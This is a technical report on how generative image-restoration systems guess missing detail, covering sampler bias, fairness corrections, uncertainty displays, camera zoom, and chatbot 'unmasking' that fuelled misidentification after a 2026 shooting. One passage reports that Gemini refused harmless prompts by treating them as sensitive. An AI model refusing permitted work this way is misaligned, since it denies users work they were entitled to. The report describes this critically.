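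Here x is the full-size picture, y is the input, and ∇ log stands for the change to the pixels that raises the log probability fastest.

A program that only followed this combined direction would climb to a nearby peak of probability and stay there. Langevin dynamics, the method that Jalal and colleagues use, adds fresh random noise ξ at every step:

new x = x + γ ∇ log p(x | y) + √(2γ) ξ

The noise lets the picture leave a peak. With very small steps γ and a very long run, the program spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice, the program starts with a lot of noise and gradually reduces it, because moving between peaks could otherwise take far too long.

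The cat and dog experiment shows how well this can work. When Jalal and colleagues reduced each photograph to a single pixel, the sampler trained on 20% cats got 102 of 125 cats and 106 of 500 dogs wrong. A program that ignored the pixel and returned a cat 20% of the time would, on average, get 100 of each wrong. So with almost no evidence, the sampler relied on its prior without exaggerating it.

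Posterior sampling loses some accuracy. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that its error is never more than about twice the lowest possible. In the earlier example with 80% dogs, sampling was wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% for always returning a dog.

Posterior sampling leaves the choice of prior to whoever assembled the training data. But users can notice that prior by running the system several times on the same input and comparing the faces. They can't see these alternatives with a method that always returns the same face.

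### Why practical samplers miss the posterior

Newer methods use diffusion models, which are faster but less exact. DDRM, for example, needs only about 20 steps. It describes the picture in coordinates that match the shrinking operation, so it can separate what the input measures from what it doesn't.

Another widely used method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), approximates the second term of the equation. Halfway through the process, a noisy picture could still turn into many different finished pictures. The exact calculation works out how probable the input would be for each of them and averages those probabilities. *Constrained Particle Seeking* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation, because it often means generating many finished pictures at every step. DPS instead averages the finished pictures first and checks only how well that average fits the input.

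The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose a noisy picture could become a face with a cheek brightness of 0.2 or one of 0.8, and the input shows 0.5. The average of the two faces matches the input exactly, although neither face does.

*Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simple problem with two clusters of possible originals, each with half of the posterior probability. DPS drew about 99% of its samples from the cluster that fitted the input better. Errors in learning could not have caused this imbalance, because DPS had the exact prior.

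They explain that DPS treats the input as more reliable than it is, roughly as if it had counted the same evidence more than once. This doesn't always favour the majority. For the blurred face from the start of the report, the prior is 4 to 1 for the majority and the evidence is 2 to 1 for the minority, so the correct odds are 2 to 1 for the majority. Counting the evidence twice makes the odds even, and counting it three times makes them 2 to 1 for the minority. An auditor who knows only that a product uses DPS therefore can't predict which group it will favour.

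Another problem with the usual code is that its corrections towards the input stay large near the end of the process, so the picture jumps back and forth instead of settling. Porteous and colleagues show that smaller steps don't fix this. Many developers stop the corrections early, which introduces another bias. *DAPS++* (2025) cites studies in which DPS behaved more like a search for the most probable completion than like a true sampler.

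A better algorithm could reduce these errors, but Gupta and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, no algorithm can be both fast and accurate on every problem. One-way functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist.

Gupta and colleagues' proof builds an inpainting problem from a one-way function f. Each original consists of a random string of bits s and the result f(s). Producing a complete original is easy, because the program can pick s first and then calculate f(s). But if the input shows only f(s), filling in the missing part means finding s, which requires reversing the function. Gupta and colleagues encoded the bits so that a diffusion model of reasonable size can still represent the prior accurately, so completing the input is hard even for a model with an accurate prior.

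A slow method that works in general is to generate complete pictures at random and keep the first one that matches the input. If a random face had an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each of the 256 pixels in a 16 × 16 input, this would take about 10²⁵⁶ attempts. Real pixels are related, so the number would be smaller, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues proved that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no method can be much faster on the hardest problems.

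Photographs of faces are very different from the problem in the proof and may be much easier to handle. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) gives error bounds for a sampler even when the posterior has several separate clusters, but the developer must know exactly how the original turned into the input. That is more realistic for a scanner than for an old photograph that someone has scanned, cropped and compressed. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* notes that for many other samplers, nobody has proved that the results approach the true posterior. The fairness theorems about posterior sampling therefore don't automatically cover these products, and a developer still has to audit the products.

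### Adding fairness to the training objective

A developer can also reward a model during training for keeping people in their own group. The upsampler pSp uses a network trained to calculate a StyleGAN code directly from the small image, whereas PULSE searches for one. Its fairer version, fair-pSp, samples training faces in a controlled mix of groups, adds a penalty based on the group labels that a classifier predicts, and uses contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent similar examples similarly and different ones differently.

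Fair-pSp put fewer faces in the wrong racial group than pSp did, whichever collection it was trained on. Its pictures were about as close to the originals as pSp's and no blurrier. The benchmark tested the three changes together, so its results don't show how much the penalty contributed. On the skewed collection, the three changes improved on pSp by less than balanced data alone did.

Like pSp, fair-pSp returns one fixed face for each input. If the input is compatible with two groups, one of them never appears, however often the user tries. The penalty also depends on a classifier, so the model can learn the classifier's mistakes. An audit that uses the same classifier would then count those mistakes as successes.

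Developers of text-to-image models use similar methods, usually training a finished model a little further. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) compares published results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about occupations. It measures how far the groups' shares are from equal, where 0 means equal shares. Further training with a fairness objective reduced this distance from 0.564 to 0.050 for gender and from 0.558 to 0.198 for race, but hardly changed it for age (0.752 to 0.746). A standard measure of the difference between the generated pictures and a reference collection rose from 120 to 162, which indicates worse pictures.

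In both cases the developer chooses the groups and the target before the user sees the system. A user who cares about a group the developer left out, such as older people, may get no benefit and has no setting to adjust.

### Keeping guidance from amplifying a skew

Guidance can undo some of this work. In the earlier "an engineer" example, men make up 67% of the pictures at guidance strength 1 and 89% at strength 3. At strength 7, the default that Kim and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion 3, they would make up more than 99%.

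Kim and colleagues split the total bias into two parts. Model bias is the distance from the target at a reference guidance strength, and guidance bias is what changing that strength adds. In the example, with a target of 50% men and a reference strength of 1, the model bias is 17 percentage points. Raising the strength to 3 adds 22 points of guidance bias.

Lowering the guidance strength would reduce the skew, but the pictures would follow the prompt less closely. Kim and colleagues instead change how the system calculates guidance. At each step, most generators make one prediction with the user's prompt and another with an empty prompt, then push the picture away from the second prediction and towards the first. If the empty prompt tends to produce women, this pushes the picture towards men.

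They found signs of this in FLUX.2. For jobs that mostly men do in the United States, stronger guidance increased the male majority in 96% of the combinations of job and prompt wording. For jobs that mostly women do, it increased the female majority in only 40%.

The StayFair method shifts the numerical representation of the empty prompt towards "male" or "female". For each prompt, it searches for the shift that brings the share of women at the lowest strength closest to the share at the highest. In tests on 33 occupations at five strengths, the share of women in FLUX.2's images varied with strength by an average of 15.9 percentage points without StayFair and 8.4 with it. Scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt stayed almost the same.

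Most of the skew remained, with the average distance from an even split at the worst strength for each occupation falling from 44 points to 36, so one sex still made up about 86% of the faces. StayFair is meant to stabilise the model's own shares, and correcting them takes a separate method. StayFair had a smaller effect on race in Stable Diffusion 3, where the average bias fell from 48.3 to 45.1 points. The search also requires test pictures for every new prompt. A quicker version needs only ten, but its results are slightly worse.

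StayFair is more useful when combined with a model that a developer has already debiased. Developers usually train and test such models at a single strength, the setting that controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. When Kim and colleagues varied the strength in one debiased version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of women moved by 19.3 points, and StayFair reduced this to 9.4. In tools that let people set the strength, a user who only wants a closer match to the prompt may therefore unknowingly change who appears in the picture.

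### Steering a batch towards chosen shares

*Debias Anything* uses guidance to set the shares directly. The operator writes a short sentence describing each group, such as "a photo of an old person", and a neutral sentence about a person. An existing model converts text and pictures into comparable lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists for a group's sentence and the neutral sentence gives a direction. A small additional network uses the generator's internal activity to estimate where each unfinished picture lies along that direction.

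The system then assigns every picture in a batch to a group so that the batch meets its target. Suppose the target for ten pictures is five women and five men, but eight are on course to show men. The system picks the three of those eight that are closest to showing women and steers them in that direction. It recalculates the assignment at every step.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, d'Audiffret and colleagues' method reduced the distance from equal shares to about 0.20 for gender, age and race, and the pictures came slightly closer to the reference collection. DiffLens did much better on gender and age, with distances below 0.05, but worse on race, at 0.40. It also needs labelled pictures for each attribute, whereas their method needs only sentences.

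The push can make pictures more alike. In examples from a face generator, every face ended up frontal and centred, so d'Audiffret and colleagues added a second push towards rarer pictures. Steering one attribute can also change another. For example, changing the share of people with glasses changed the share of women. The method can only strengthen what the generator can already draw, and male nurses remained hard to produce. The main comparisons used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

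The target also applies only to a batch. A single picture can't be half male and half female, so a service that returns one picture per request would have to balance its results across requests.

Whoever runs the generator writes the sentences and sets the target distribution. With an open model this can be the user, but in a commercial app it would normally be the company. The operator can set a group's share to zero as easily as to one half, which would remove the group completely. d'Audiffret and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that their method can enforce a distribution but can't show which distribution is fair.

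### Using photographs of the same person

To restore a picture of a known person, the developer can replace the population's prior with one for that individual. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for face images shrunk by a factor of up to 16 in each direction.

The system first covers the face in the small image but keeps the background, because the few remaining pixels of the face could mislead it. It then aligns another photograph of the person with the covered area as a guide to pose and expression. A separate list of numbers represents the person's identity. The system adjusts this list using a few more photographs, which takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

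Yang and colleagues tested the system on 586 pictures of 56 people and used face analysis software to compare the results with the originals. The table shows the strongest method that works without reference photographs and two that use them, the new system and an older method.

| At 16 times enlargement | Accepted as the same person | Same race label | Same expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DifFace (no reference) | 73.0% | 77.3% | 67.4% |
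| Yang and colleagues' system | 89.6% | 96.6% | 66.2% |
| ASFFNet (older, with reference) | 21.4% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

ASFFNet did poorly even with a photograph of the right person because it depends on a close match between the reference and the small image, which is difficult when so few pixels remain. The new system gained little from more than about five photographs. It did no better than DifFace on expression because it takes the expression largely from the reference, so a restored portrait may show the right person with the wrong expression.

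The failure is more serious when the photographs show the wrong person. Yang and colleagues fitted the identity numbers to one person and then restored pictures of someone else. The restored faces took on features of the first person, while the background stayed the same. The researchers present this as evidence that the system has learned identity separately from the rest of the picture. A wrong reference can also override the input, because the system has covered the pixels that might have shown the mismatch. Shrinking the result and comparing it with the uncovered input could expose some of these errors.

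Whoever selects the photographs chooses the prior and can replace it. Someone who later sees only the sharp face can't tell which photographs shaped it, or that the system used any.

### Rewriting the prompt

An operator can rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. If the rewriting model adds "woman" to half of the requests for a doctor and the generator follows the prompt, at least half of the pictures will show women, whatever the generator's default. This requires no training and no access to the generator's internals, and the operator can change the proportions in minutes.

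The rewriting model has to recognise which details the user left open. Google's Gemini app failed to do this in February 2024, although it's not certain that prompt rewriting was the cause. Its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings angered people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

Besides the tuning error described earlier, Raghavan reported that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Gizmodo also mentions an apparent refusal to draw white people. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get what they ask for.

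He refers only to "tuning" and doesn't specify whether Google had retrained the image model, rewritten prompts or done both. The episode is therefore good evidence that a hidden correction can override a user's request, but weaker evidence about prompt rewriting in particular.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. A useful test would include both prompts that leave a person's race open and prompts that determine it, since a correction can improve the outputs for the first kind and worsen them for the second.

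Users can usually override a rewritten prompt by describing the person they want. But if the app doesn't show them the rewritten prompt, they can't tell whether a detail came from the generator's training or from the company's instructions. Rewriting can also be done openly, as in the system by Nizam and Davis, which lets the user choose the target shares and records where the figures came from.

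Developers still expand prompts. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can also search the web while it expands a request. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes checking the prompt, any uploaded picture and the result for prohibited content, but not for demographic balance.

A small test from April 2026 suggests that the old defaults can still appear. In Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, ChatGPT drew a doctor as a white man in his early 50s, a nurse as a white woman in her late 20s and a chief executive as a white man in his mid-50s. The prompt for the doctor gave no demographic details. Three pictures are too few to show how often this happens, but they are consistent with the white default that Balestri found in a much larger audit.

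## Showing users which parts of an output were guessed

Developers don't know about every skew and can't remove them all, so it helps users to see which parts of a picture came from the input and which parts the system guessed. The system can show alternatives, mark unreliable areas, or keep the original input for comparison.

### Several completions and the spread between them

The simplest display is a row of alternatives. With the 2-to-1 posterior from the start of the report, a single run of a posterior sampler usually returns the majority face, and the user can't tell that another face was possible. Six runs will include at least one minority face 91% of the time. A group with a probability of 10% needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of appearing. A tool can shorten the row by choosing completions that differ as much as possible, like the licence plates with a 0, a 1 and an 8, but the row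 no longer shows how probable each one is.

Many systems instead produce a map of how uncertain each pixel is, often by measuring how much its value varies between runs. In *Patch-PODiff-ViT* (2026), the maps for faces showed the most uncertainty around fine details such as the eyes, mouth and hair. A map takes up less space than a row of faces, but it doesn't show which pixels change together. Uncertainty on a cheek could mean that the possible outputs show people with different skin colours, or only that a shadow differs.

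The spread also measures only how much a system's completions differ from each other, which may have little to do with how far they are from the original. Suppose a cheek has a brightness of 0.8 in light-skinned completions and 0.3 in dark-skinned ones. If half the runs produce each, the standard deviation is 0.25. If 97% produce light skin, it falls to 0.085, and the map shows the cheek as fairly certain. For a dark-skinned person, most completions would be wrong by 0.5, almost six times the displayed spread.

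The 97% figure is realistic, because PULSE produced roughly that share of white faces from nearly uninformative inputs after training on skewed data. At that rate, ten runs would have a 74% chance of producing only white faces, and a user who saw them could reasonably conclude that the photograph showed a white person.

Bad approximations can have the same effect. In the test by Porteous and colleagues, diffusion posterior sampling drew about 99% of its samples from one of two equally probable clusters, so a user would rarely have seen the other. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) compared several ways of giving a range for each pixel of a scan. A group of separately trained networks gave the narrowest ranges, which contained the true value least often.

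### Why realistic pictures carry more uncertainty

Users can't rely on sharpness as a sign of accuracy. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved that the errors of a restoration become harder to predict as it becomes more realistic. They define a problem's inherent uncertainty as the spread of possible originals once the input is known. No method's errors can be less uncertain than this, and a perfectly realistic method's errors are at least twice as uncertain.

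To see where the doubling comes from, suppose the input leaves one pixel's brightness uncertain, with a variance of 0.01. A system that always returns the average of the possible values has an error variance of 0.01, but its pictures look blurry. A system that produces realistic pictures has to return values that vary as much as the real ones do. It has no information about how the original deviates from the average, so its own deviation is independent of the true one. The variances of the two deviations add up, and the error has a variance of 0.02.

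For whole images, Cohen and colleagues measure the spread with entropy power, a quantity from information theory. The uncertainty is exactly double when the possible originals follow a bell curve, and at least double otherwise. They also found that in images with many pixels, a small gain in realism can greatly increase uncertainty.

The tests covered a range of upsamplers on photographs enlarged four times, and diffusion models on inpainting. None of the models combined high realism with low uncertainty. The tests used an upper bound on entropy because entropy itself is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they are weaker evidence than the proof.

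### Separating measured detail from guessed detail

A map can also be based on the input itself. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) divides a reconstructed image into the part that the measurement determines and the null-space part, which the measurement can't detect. It then makes a separate error map for each part.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the input was an average of 0.5 and the completion was (0.7, 0.3). Suppose the original was (0.4, 0.6).

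| | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Part determined by the input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detail the model added | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| True detail in the original | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Null-space hallucination map | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The last row is the added detail minus the true detail. It shows that the model made the left pixel too bright and the right one too dark, although the completion matches the input exactly.

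The map for the measured part can be computed without the original. If the system had returned (0.8, 0.4), the average would be 0.6, and this map would show an error of 0.1 in both pixels. The null-space map requires the original, so an auditor with test images can use it, but an app that has only the user's blurred photograph can't. The app could display the second row of the table, which shows how much detail the model added but not whether that detail is right.

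The null-space map is more specific than an ordinary error map because it shows only errors caused by the prior. When Bhadra and colleagues simulated brain scans with a third of the usual measurements, noise created a false structure in the results of all three methods they tested. This structure appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map. One of the methods, a neural network trained on scans of adults, produced few null-space errors on other adults. When the scans came from children and a different machine, it did about as badly as the other two methods, which used no training data.

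More recent work tries to estimate these errors without the original. *Interpretable Orthogonal Latent Diffusion with Scale-Selective Uncertainty for Medical Image Super-Resolution* (2026) found that unweighted uncertainty about fine detail mostly indicated errors in general, while a weighted version was better at identifying wrong detail that the measurements didn't support.

When a face has been shrunk by a factor of 32, a map of added detail would cover almost all of the reconstructed face. The map could also fail to show a wrong guess about skin colour, because a system can reconstruct a dark cheek as light skin in dim light and still get the pixel values right.

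### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to decide how much uncertainty to show. Suppose a program reads blurred digits on licence plates and gives each possible digit a probability. The operator wants it to display a list that contains the true digit 90% of the time.

1. Collect plates with known digits that the program did not see in training, for example 99 of them. This is the calibration set.
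2. Give each plate a score of 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true digit. A high score means a bad guess.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. For n plates, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new plate, list every digit whose score would be no higher than that value.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the program lists every digit with a probability of at least 15%. For a plate with probabilities of 50% for 0, 25% for 8 and 20% for 1, it would show all three.

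The method works because the new plate comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the lowest 90 places 90% of the time. This holds even if the program is bad at reading digits, though its lists will be longer. The method fails if the new plates come from a different source, such as another country or a darker road.

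Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025) extend the idea to whole pictures in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* by dividing an enlarged image into trusted and untrusted areas. They run the upsampler several times, measure how much each pixel varies, and average that variation over neighbouring pixels, because an edge that moves by a pixel or two between runs would otherwise look more uncertain than it is. Pixels whose averaged variation is below a threshold t count as trusted.

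To set the threshold, they enlarge shrunken calibration images and compare the results with the originals. They choose the highest t for which

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where wᵢ is the largest error at any trusted pixel of calibration image i, and α is the error the operator is willing to accept. The 3 is the largest possible error and stands in for the new picture, whose error is unknown. With α = 0.1, the rule needs at least 29 calibration images before it can trust any pixel.

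The method needs no access to the upsampler's internals, so it also works with commercial services. In tests on photographs of landscapes, buildings, food and other scenes, the actual error stayed just below the chosen limit. But the untrusted area could be very large, especially when the researchers used human judgments of visible differences. It shrank when they blurred both pictures before comparing them, because isolated wrong pixels then counted for less.

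The calibration images should not come from the upsampler's training data, but this is hard to ensure for a model trained on much of the internet. Adame and colleagues show that overlap does limited damage. If 100 of 400 calibration images had leaked into the training data, the guaranteed limit would rise by about a third.

Their standard error measure compares colours, so it doesn't directly measure changes in a person's apparent race or age. The method allows an operator who cares about such changes to have people mark them on the calibration images.

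Other researchers have adapted conformal prediction to different displays. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, combine it with posterior samples to give a guaranteed bound on the quality of a whole image. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) uses it to mark likely failures in upscaled endoscopic images.

### When 90% overall means 70% for a minority

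These guarantees hold only on average over everyone. If the lists contain the truth for 95% of a group that makes up 80% of cases, and for 70% of everyone else, the overall rate is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

The operator can truthfully advertise 90% coverage even though the lists omit the right answer six times as often for the minority. Such a gap can develop when the model is less accurate for the smaller group, because the larger group has more influence on the threshold. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), using a program that guessed people's occupations from photographs. Its lists contained the right occupation 89.7% of the time, but coverage differed by 11.4 percentage points between the best and worst age groups.

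*With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed equalized coverage, which gives every group its own guarantee, usually by calibrating a separate threshold for each group. In the occupation example, separate thresholds reduced the gap to 2.6 points.

The number of thresholds grows quickly when the operator combines attributes. Seven racial groups, two sexes and six age bands would need 84 thresholds, each with its own calibration images. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) therefore proposes a method that selects the groups that need an adjustment instead of treating every combination separately.

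Completions have a more basic problem, because the threshold depends on the person's group, and with a blurred face the group may be what the system has to guess. A cautious operator could use the worst-served group's threshold for everyone. Every group would then have at least 90% coverage, but most users would see longer lists or larger untrusted areas than they need.

### How people use the warnings

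Cresswell and colleagues tested what people do with such lists. They recruited 600 people for three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph, an occupation from a short biography, and an emotion from a voice recording. For each task, 50 people worked without help and three groups of 50 received lists, with each group's lists produced by a different method. Everyone had to choose a single answer.

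The lists usually improved people's answers, but they helped some groups more than others. The table compares the group that benefited most with the group that benefited least. A value of 1 means the lists raised the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for both.

| Task | Ordinary conformal lists | Lists with equalized coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 1.26 | 1.51 |
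| Occupation from a biography | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalized coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. To include the correct answer more often for a difficult group, the program has to give that group longer lists, which are less useful. In the photograph task, the difference in average list length between age groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 occupations. Compared with working without help, ordinary lists raised people's odds of answering correctly about older people by 8%, while lists with equalized coverage lowered them by 9%. Neither change was statistically significant, so the consistent pattern across the tasks is stronger evidence than this result.

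Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the length of the lists instead. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also argues that coverage is only an intermediate step and that fairness depends on the final decisions. But lists of equal length will omit the correct label more often for the difficult group, which matters if people treat the list as complete. The experiment tested lists of labels, and people may respond differently to a coloured map on a face.

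A map of the guessed areas could also lead viewers to take every unmarked area of a picture as real. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) cites research on a similar mistake, the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI-generated pictures wrongly assume that unlabelled pictures involve no AI.

### Cameras that invent detail

Users may not know there is anything to check if the guessing happens inside the camera. Google's *Inside Pixel 10 Pro's 100x AI-Powered Pro Zoom Camera* describes how the phone uses generative AI to rebuild distant subjects with new pixels. One early 100x photograph, described by Android Authority, showed a passenger jet with very thin wings and a detached engine.

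The Pixel 11 Pro extended the zoom range to 120x in August 2026. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the phone turned writing too small to read into nonsense shapes. Google does not apply the generative step to people on either phone, which avoids the demographic errors described in this report. Honor's Magic 8 Pro also offers generative enhancement at 30x and above, according to Android Central's *Google Pixel 11 Pro camera review*.

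Since the Pixel 10, Google's camera app has attached Content Credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made, to every JPEG photograph. Lynch and Hanna explain that Google labels ordinary photographs too because of the implied truth effect, in which people assume unlabeled images are authentic when others are labeled as AI-generated. A record can show that a camera used AI, but viewers also need to know which details the AI changed.

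Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues, in *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images*, propose storing an authenticity mask in the image file to mark invented pixels. If the camera maker can't modify the AI component, the camera fits the smooth colour adjustment that best maps the component's input to its output. Such an adjustment can brighten a sky but can't draw clouds, so where a large difference remains, the AI probably invented the content. In one test, the mask marked cloud-like shapes that the AI had added to an overexposed sky.

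A maker that controls the training can first train a network only to match real pictures, then train it further to produce realistic detail. The mask marks the pixels where the outputs of the two versions differ. It correctly marked a Korean character that had changed into another, and digits 9 and 6 that had come to look like 0. A mask for a 12-megapixel photograph takes up 150 to 300 KB, or 64 to 96 KB at half resolution, compared with 2 to 4 MB for the photograph.

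The first version of the network has a prior too, so skewed training data can make it render dark skin too light. If both versions make the same mistake, the mask won't mark it. Raw files don't fully solve the problem either, because many phones merge several raw exposures into one and may use AI to do it.

### Recovering the photograph before enhancement

A mask shows where the camera invented detail but not what the picture looked like before. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to undo the enhancement. When someone takes a photograph, the camera briefly has both the unenhanced and the enhanced version. It trains a 180 KB neural network to calculate the difference between them and saves the network in the image file. A viewer can later run the network on the enhanced picture and subtract the result.

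In tests, the recovered pictures had a typical error of about 2% of the brightness range for natural scenes and 1.5% for low-light pictures. A much larger network without the stored information did nearly as well on natural scenes, but its error in low light was about 7% because it couldn't determine how dark the original had been. Saving the difference as a compressed JPEG of the same size was also much less accurate.

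The published examples include pictures in which enhancement had changed GQB to 608 on a licence plate, broken a QR code, and turned a person's brown eyes green. In each case, the recovered picture was close to the version before enhancement. That version can be blurry, and the blur lets the viewer see how little the camera recorded.

The method isn't ready for phones yet. Training the small network took about three seconds per photograph on a powerful desktop graphics card, and each type of enhancement needs its own pretrained component. Masud and colleagues leave open how to protect the stored network from tampering. For the natural scenes, they used the output of an upsampler trained only to match real pictures as the "authentic" version. The test therefore measured how well they could undo the generative step, not how close they came to the real scene.

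Keeping the unenhanced photograph is simpler but takes more storage space. The Pixel 10 Pro saves both the original and the enhanced version, according to Android Authority. Google's separate Zoom Enhance tool saves its result as a copy, and Google tells users to press and hold the picture to compare it with the original.

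## Completed photographs as evidence

Invented details are usually harmless in a holiday photograph, but they can do serious damage when people use a picture to work out who committed a crime. In January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent in a still from an eyewitness video. Within hours, a clear picture of an unmasked face was circulating, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026).

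The picture soon spread with the name Steve Grove. By the next morning people were attacking the Facebook page of Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Missouri. They also targeted Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Neither man was connected to the shooting, and news organisations later identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

Cooper and Farid (2026), who later tested this kind of unmasking, write that the picture led to the publisher being misidentified. NPR could not establish where the name came from. The gun shop owner pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair, so his attackers had probably gone by his name rather than the face in the picture. The picture may have done harm mainly by making a baseless rumour look supported by evidence.

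A similar case had occurred in 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A widely shared surveillance photograph of the suspect turned out to be an AI-enhanced version of a grainy image. Cooper and Farid describe the facial features in the enhanced version as almost entirely fabricated.

### What a completed face can add

The designers of PULSE had warned that nobody could use it to identify a blurred person. A short calculation shows why the warning also applies to masked faces. Let y be the photograph and x̂ the completed face. To weigh the evidence against a suspect, we compare how probable it would be if the suspect were in the photograph (S) and if someone else were (O):

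Pr(y, x̂ | S) / Pr(y, x̂ | O) = [Pr(y | S) / Pr(y | O)] × [Pr(x̂ | y, S) / Pr(x̂ | y, O)]

The model receives only the photograph, so its chance of drawing a particular face is the same whoever is behind the mask. The last fraction is therefore 1. If the visible eyes and forehead are ten times as probable for the suspect as for someone else, the completed picture is also ten times as probable, even if the generated jaw looks exactly like the suspect's. The model was just as likely to draw that jaw for anyone with the same visible features, so an investigator who treats it as extra evidence counts those features twice.

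A completion can still help people or software use the information already in the photograph. For example, some face recognition programs may work better on a whole face than on half of one. But the evidence can get stronger only if the system receives further information about the person, such as a witness's description.

### How well chatbots unmask people

Cooper and Farid measured how close the guesses come to the real face. They took 400 portraits, 100 each of Black, white, East Asian and South Asian people, with equal numbers of women and men. They removed everything below the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to return the full face. Grok offers no automated access for editing images, so they tested it on only 80 of the faces, through its website.

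They compared each result with the original using ArcFace, a widely used face recognition program. ArcFace converts a face into 512 numbers and scores the similarity of two faces on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Original and Gemini's completion | 0.52 |
| Original and Grok's completion | 0.51 |
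| Original and ChatGPT's completion | 0.34 |
| Two people of the same sex and racial group | 0.04 |

The completions are much closer to the originals than a stranger's face would be, but the chatbots had the real eyes and forehead to copy from. Pose and lighting also matched, which may have raised the scores. On the other hand, a real mask can follow the shape of the face underneath, and a cropped photograph lacks that clue. Cooper and Farid did not score the visible half joined to a stranger's jaw, which would have shown how much the generated half contributed.

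For a more realistic test, they found news photographs of 91 US senators wearing medical masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The average similarity was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini.

Such a score counts as a match if it reaches a chosen threshold. A low threshold accepts many strangers, and a high one rejects many correct faces. The table shows how many unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits at five thresholds, according to ArcFace and a newer program, AdaFace. The last column gives the calculated number of strangers who would match in a database of a million people of the same sex and racial group.

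| Strangers accepted | Senators missed (ArcFace) | Senators missed (AdaFace) | Strangers matched per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 44.5% | 1 |

Even at the strictest threshold, ArcFace would fail to match only about 0.005% of pairs of ordinary photographs of the same person. That figure must come from a fitted curve, since there were only 100 such pairs, but the contrast is large enough that the exact value hardly matters.

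Suppose the culprit is in the database of a million and an investigator uses the strictest threshold. The search has a 48% chance of finding the culprit and returns one stranger on average, so about a third of the people it flags would be the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone it flags is innocent.

Even this estimate assumes that a completed face matches strangers no more often than a real photograph does. Cooper and Farid didn't test that, because they never searched a large database with the completed faces. A model that fills the gap with typical features could produce a face that resembles many people. People who look like the typical face in its training data would then be falsely matched most often.

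The result also varies from run to run. ChatGPT produced 100 unmasked versions of one senator, with scores from 0.29 to 0.54. The strictest ArcFace threshold is about 0.4, judging by the published averages, so the same photograph would match on some runs and fail on others. Gemini's scores ran from 0.21 to 0.36, so none of its versions would have matched at that threshold.

The 400 portraits were balanced by race, but the published scores combine all four groups, so they don't show whether unmasking works worse for some groups. The senators are famous, and Cooper and Farid note that a model may reconstruct a public figure better if its training data included many pictures of that person. An unknown agent's face would not have that advantage. The study used software to judge the faces, whereas the people who blamed Steve Grove were looking at pictures on social media. The evidence is weakest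 for Grok, the tool those people used, because the researchers did not test it on the senators.

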